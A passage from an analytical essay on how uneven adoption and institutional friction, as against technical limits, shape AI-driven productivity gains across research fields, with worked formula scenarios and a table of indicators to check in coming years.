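If the laboratory field catches up in adoption, its output rises by 30%, but the gap between the two fields falls only from 11.1 to 10.35, or by about 7%. The result is similar using Anthropic's figures for present abilities, which are 2.02 for statistics and 1.41 for chemistry. With the same rates of adoption, catching up would close 18% of the gap.

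Differences in adoption matter far more between fields with similar technical gains. In the same scenario, Anthropic expects the arts and humanities to gain about as much as statistics. If g is 15 for both historians and statisticians, but 30% of historians and 90% of statisticians adopt AI, their outputs are 5.2 and 13.6, a gap due entirely to adoption.

The result also changes if researchers depend on one another. In the formula, adopters speed up while their colleagues work at the same pace as before. If every project instead needs work from both groups in turn, the bottleneck formula applies, with a as the share of the work that becomes g times faster. The desk-based field then reaches only 6.25, because the tenth of the work done without AI limits the overall speed. The laboratory field reaches 1.75 at 60% adoption and 2.80 at 90%, so raising its adoption to 90% closes 23% of the gap.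 If adoption were 60% in the desk-based field and 90% in the laboratory field, the laboratory field would be faster, at 2.80 compared with 2.27. Real fields are somewhere between the two formulas. A mathematician can often work alone, but a clinical researcher needs an ethics board, a hospital and a statistician.

Friction can also lower g itself. Suppose a laboratory field could raise g from 3.5 to 10 with existing robots, but universities won't rearrange their buildings and budgets to use them. At 90% adoption, the robots would raise the field's output from 3.25 to 9.1 and close more than half of the remaining gap. A survey of chatbot use would miss this friction, because every chemist might already use AI.

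Published forecasts don't exactly match the inputs to either formula. LEAP's 30% is a share of papers, not of researchers, and it includes papers that discuss AI without using it. Google's survey measures adoption more directly. Codreanu and colleagues found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. But the formula requires the number of people who use AI deeply enough to get the full gain, which excludes some daily users.

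Averages can also mislead. Suppose there is a 40% chance that g is 15 in 2030 and a 60% chance that it is 2, and 90% of the field adopts AI either way. Output would be either 13.6 or 1.9. The average, about 6.6, is far from both and would be a poor basis for deciding how many laboratories to build. It is better to forecast the two cases separately and say how likely each is.

### How to tell friction from technical limits

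If friction is holding a field back, AI use should rise when a rule, a price or a training course changes, even if the models stay the same. If the limit is technical, a better model or instrument should increase use even under the same rules. The table lists some signs to look for.

| What to measure | Suggests friction if | Suggests technical limits if | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Claude Code among scientists with public code | Fields with low use catch up without a new model | Their use rises only after a better model appears | March 2027 |
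| Time saved when researchers in different fields run the same analysis with an agent | Savings are similar but use differs | Savings are smaller where use is low | December 2027 |
| Untested hypotheses and idle equipment | Equipment stands idle while researchers wait for approval | Equipment is fully booked and the backlog grows | September 2027 |
| AI use at a data archive that starts to allow an approved model | Use jumps within months | Use hardly changes | June 2028 |
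| Time from first human test to approval for AI-designed drugs | Most of the delay is in paperwork and review | Most of the delay is in following patients | December 2030 |
| AI in the abstracts and full texts of papers from 2030 | Use stays low where AI demonstrably works well | Use is low only where AI works badly | December 2031 |

The public count of Claude Code users will give the earliest result. Extending the trend in Yang's count from February 2026 gave about 10% of scientists by the end of the year, a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Differences between fields matter more here than the total. Mathematics and environmental science had the lowest rates in February, at about 1.4%, less than half the rate among economists and social scientists. Mathematics is especially useful to check because models improved so much at it during the year. If mathematicians' use jumped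 after those improvements, their low use in February was probably due more to the tool's limits than to their habits.

Yang's figures contain one hint of friction in adoption. Researchers who had first published three to ten years earlier used Claude Code less than both newer and more senior colleagues, perhaps because they avoid risks while seeking tenure. They have the most to gain from publishing more, so a simple model of competition would predict that they use it most. If they catch up once colleagues show that the tool is safe to use, caution was probably the main obstacle.

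The repeat of Google's survey would also need to ask scientists what each delayed experiment was waiting for. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't prove that physical testing is the limit, because a backlog also grows when an ethics committee is slow or a grant doesn't cover a technician. The extra question would separate these causes, and would give an answer much sooner than waiting until 2031 to count papers.
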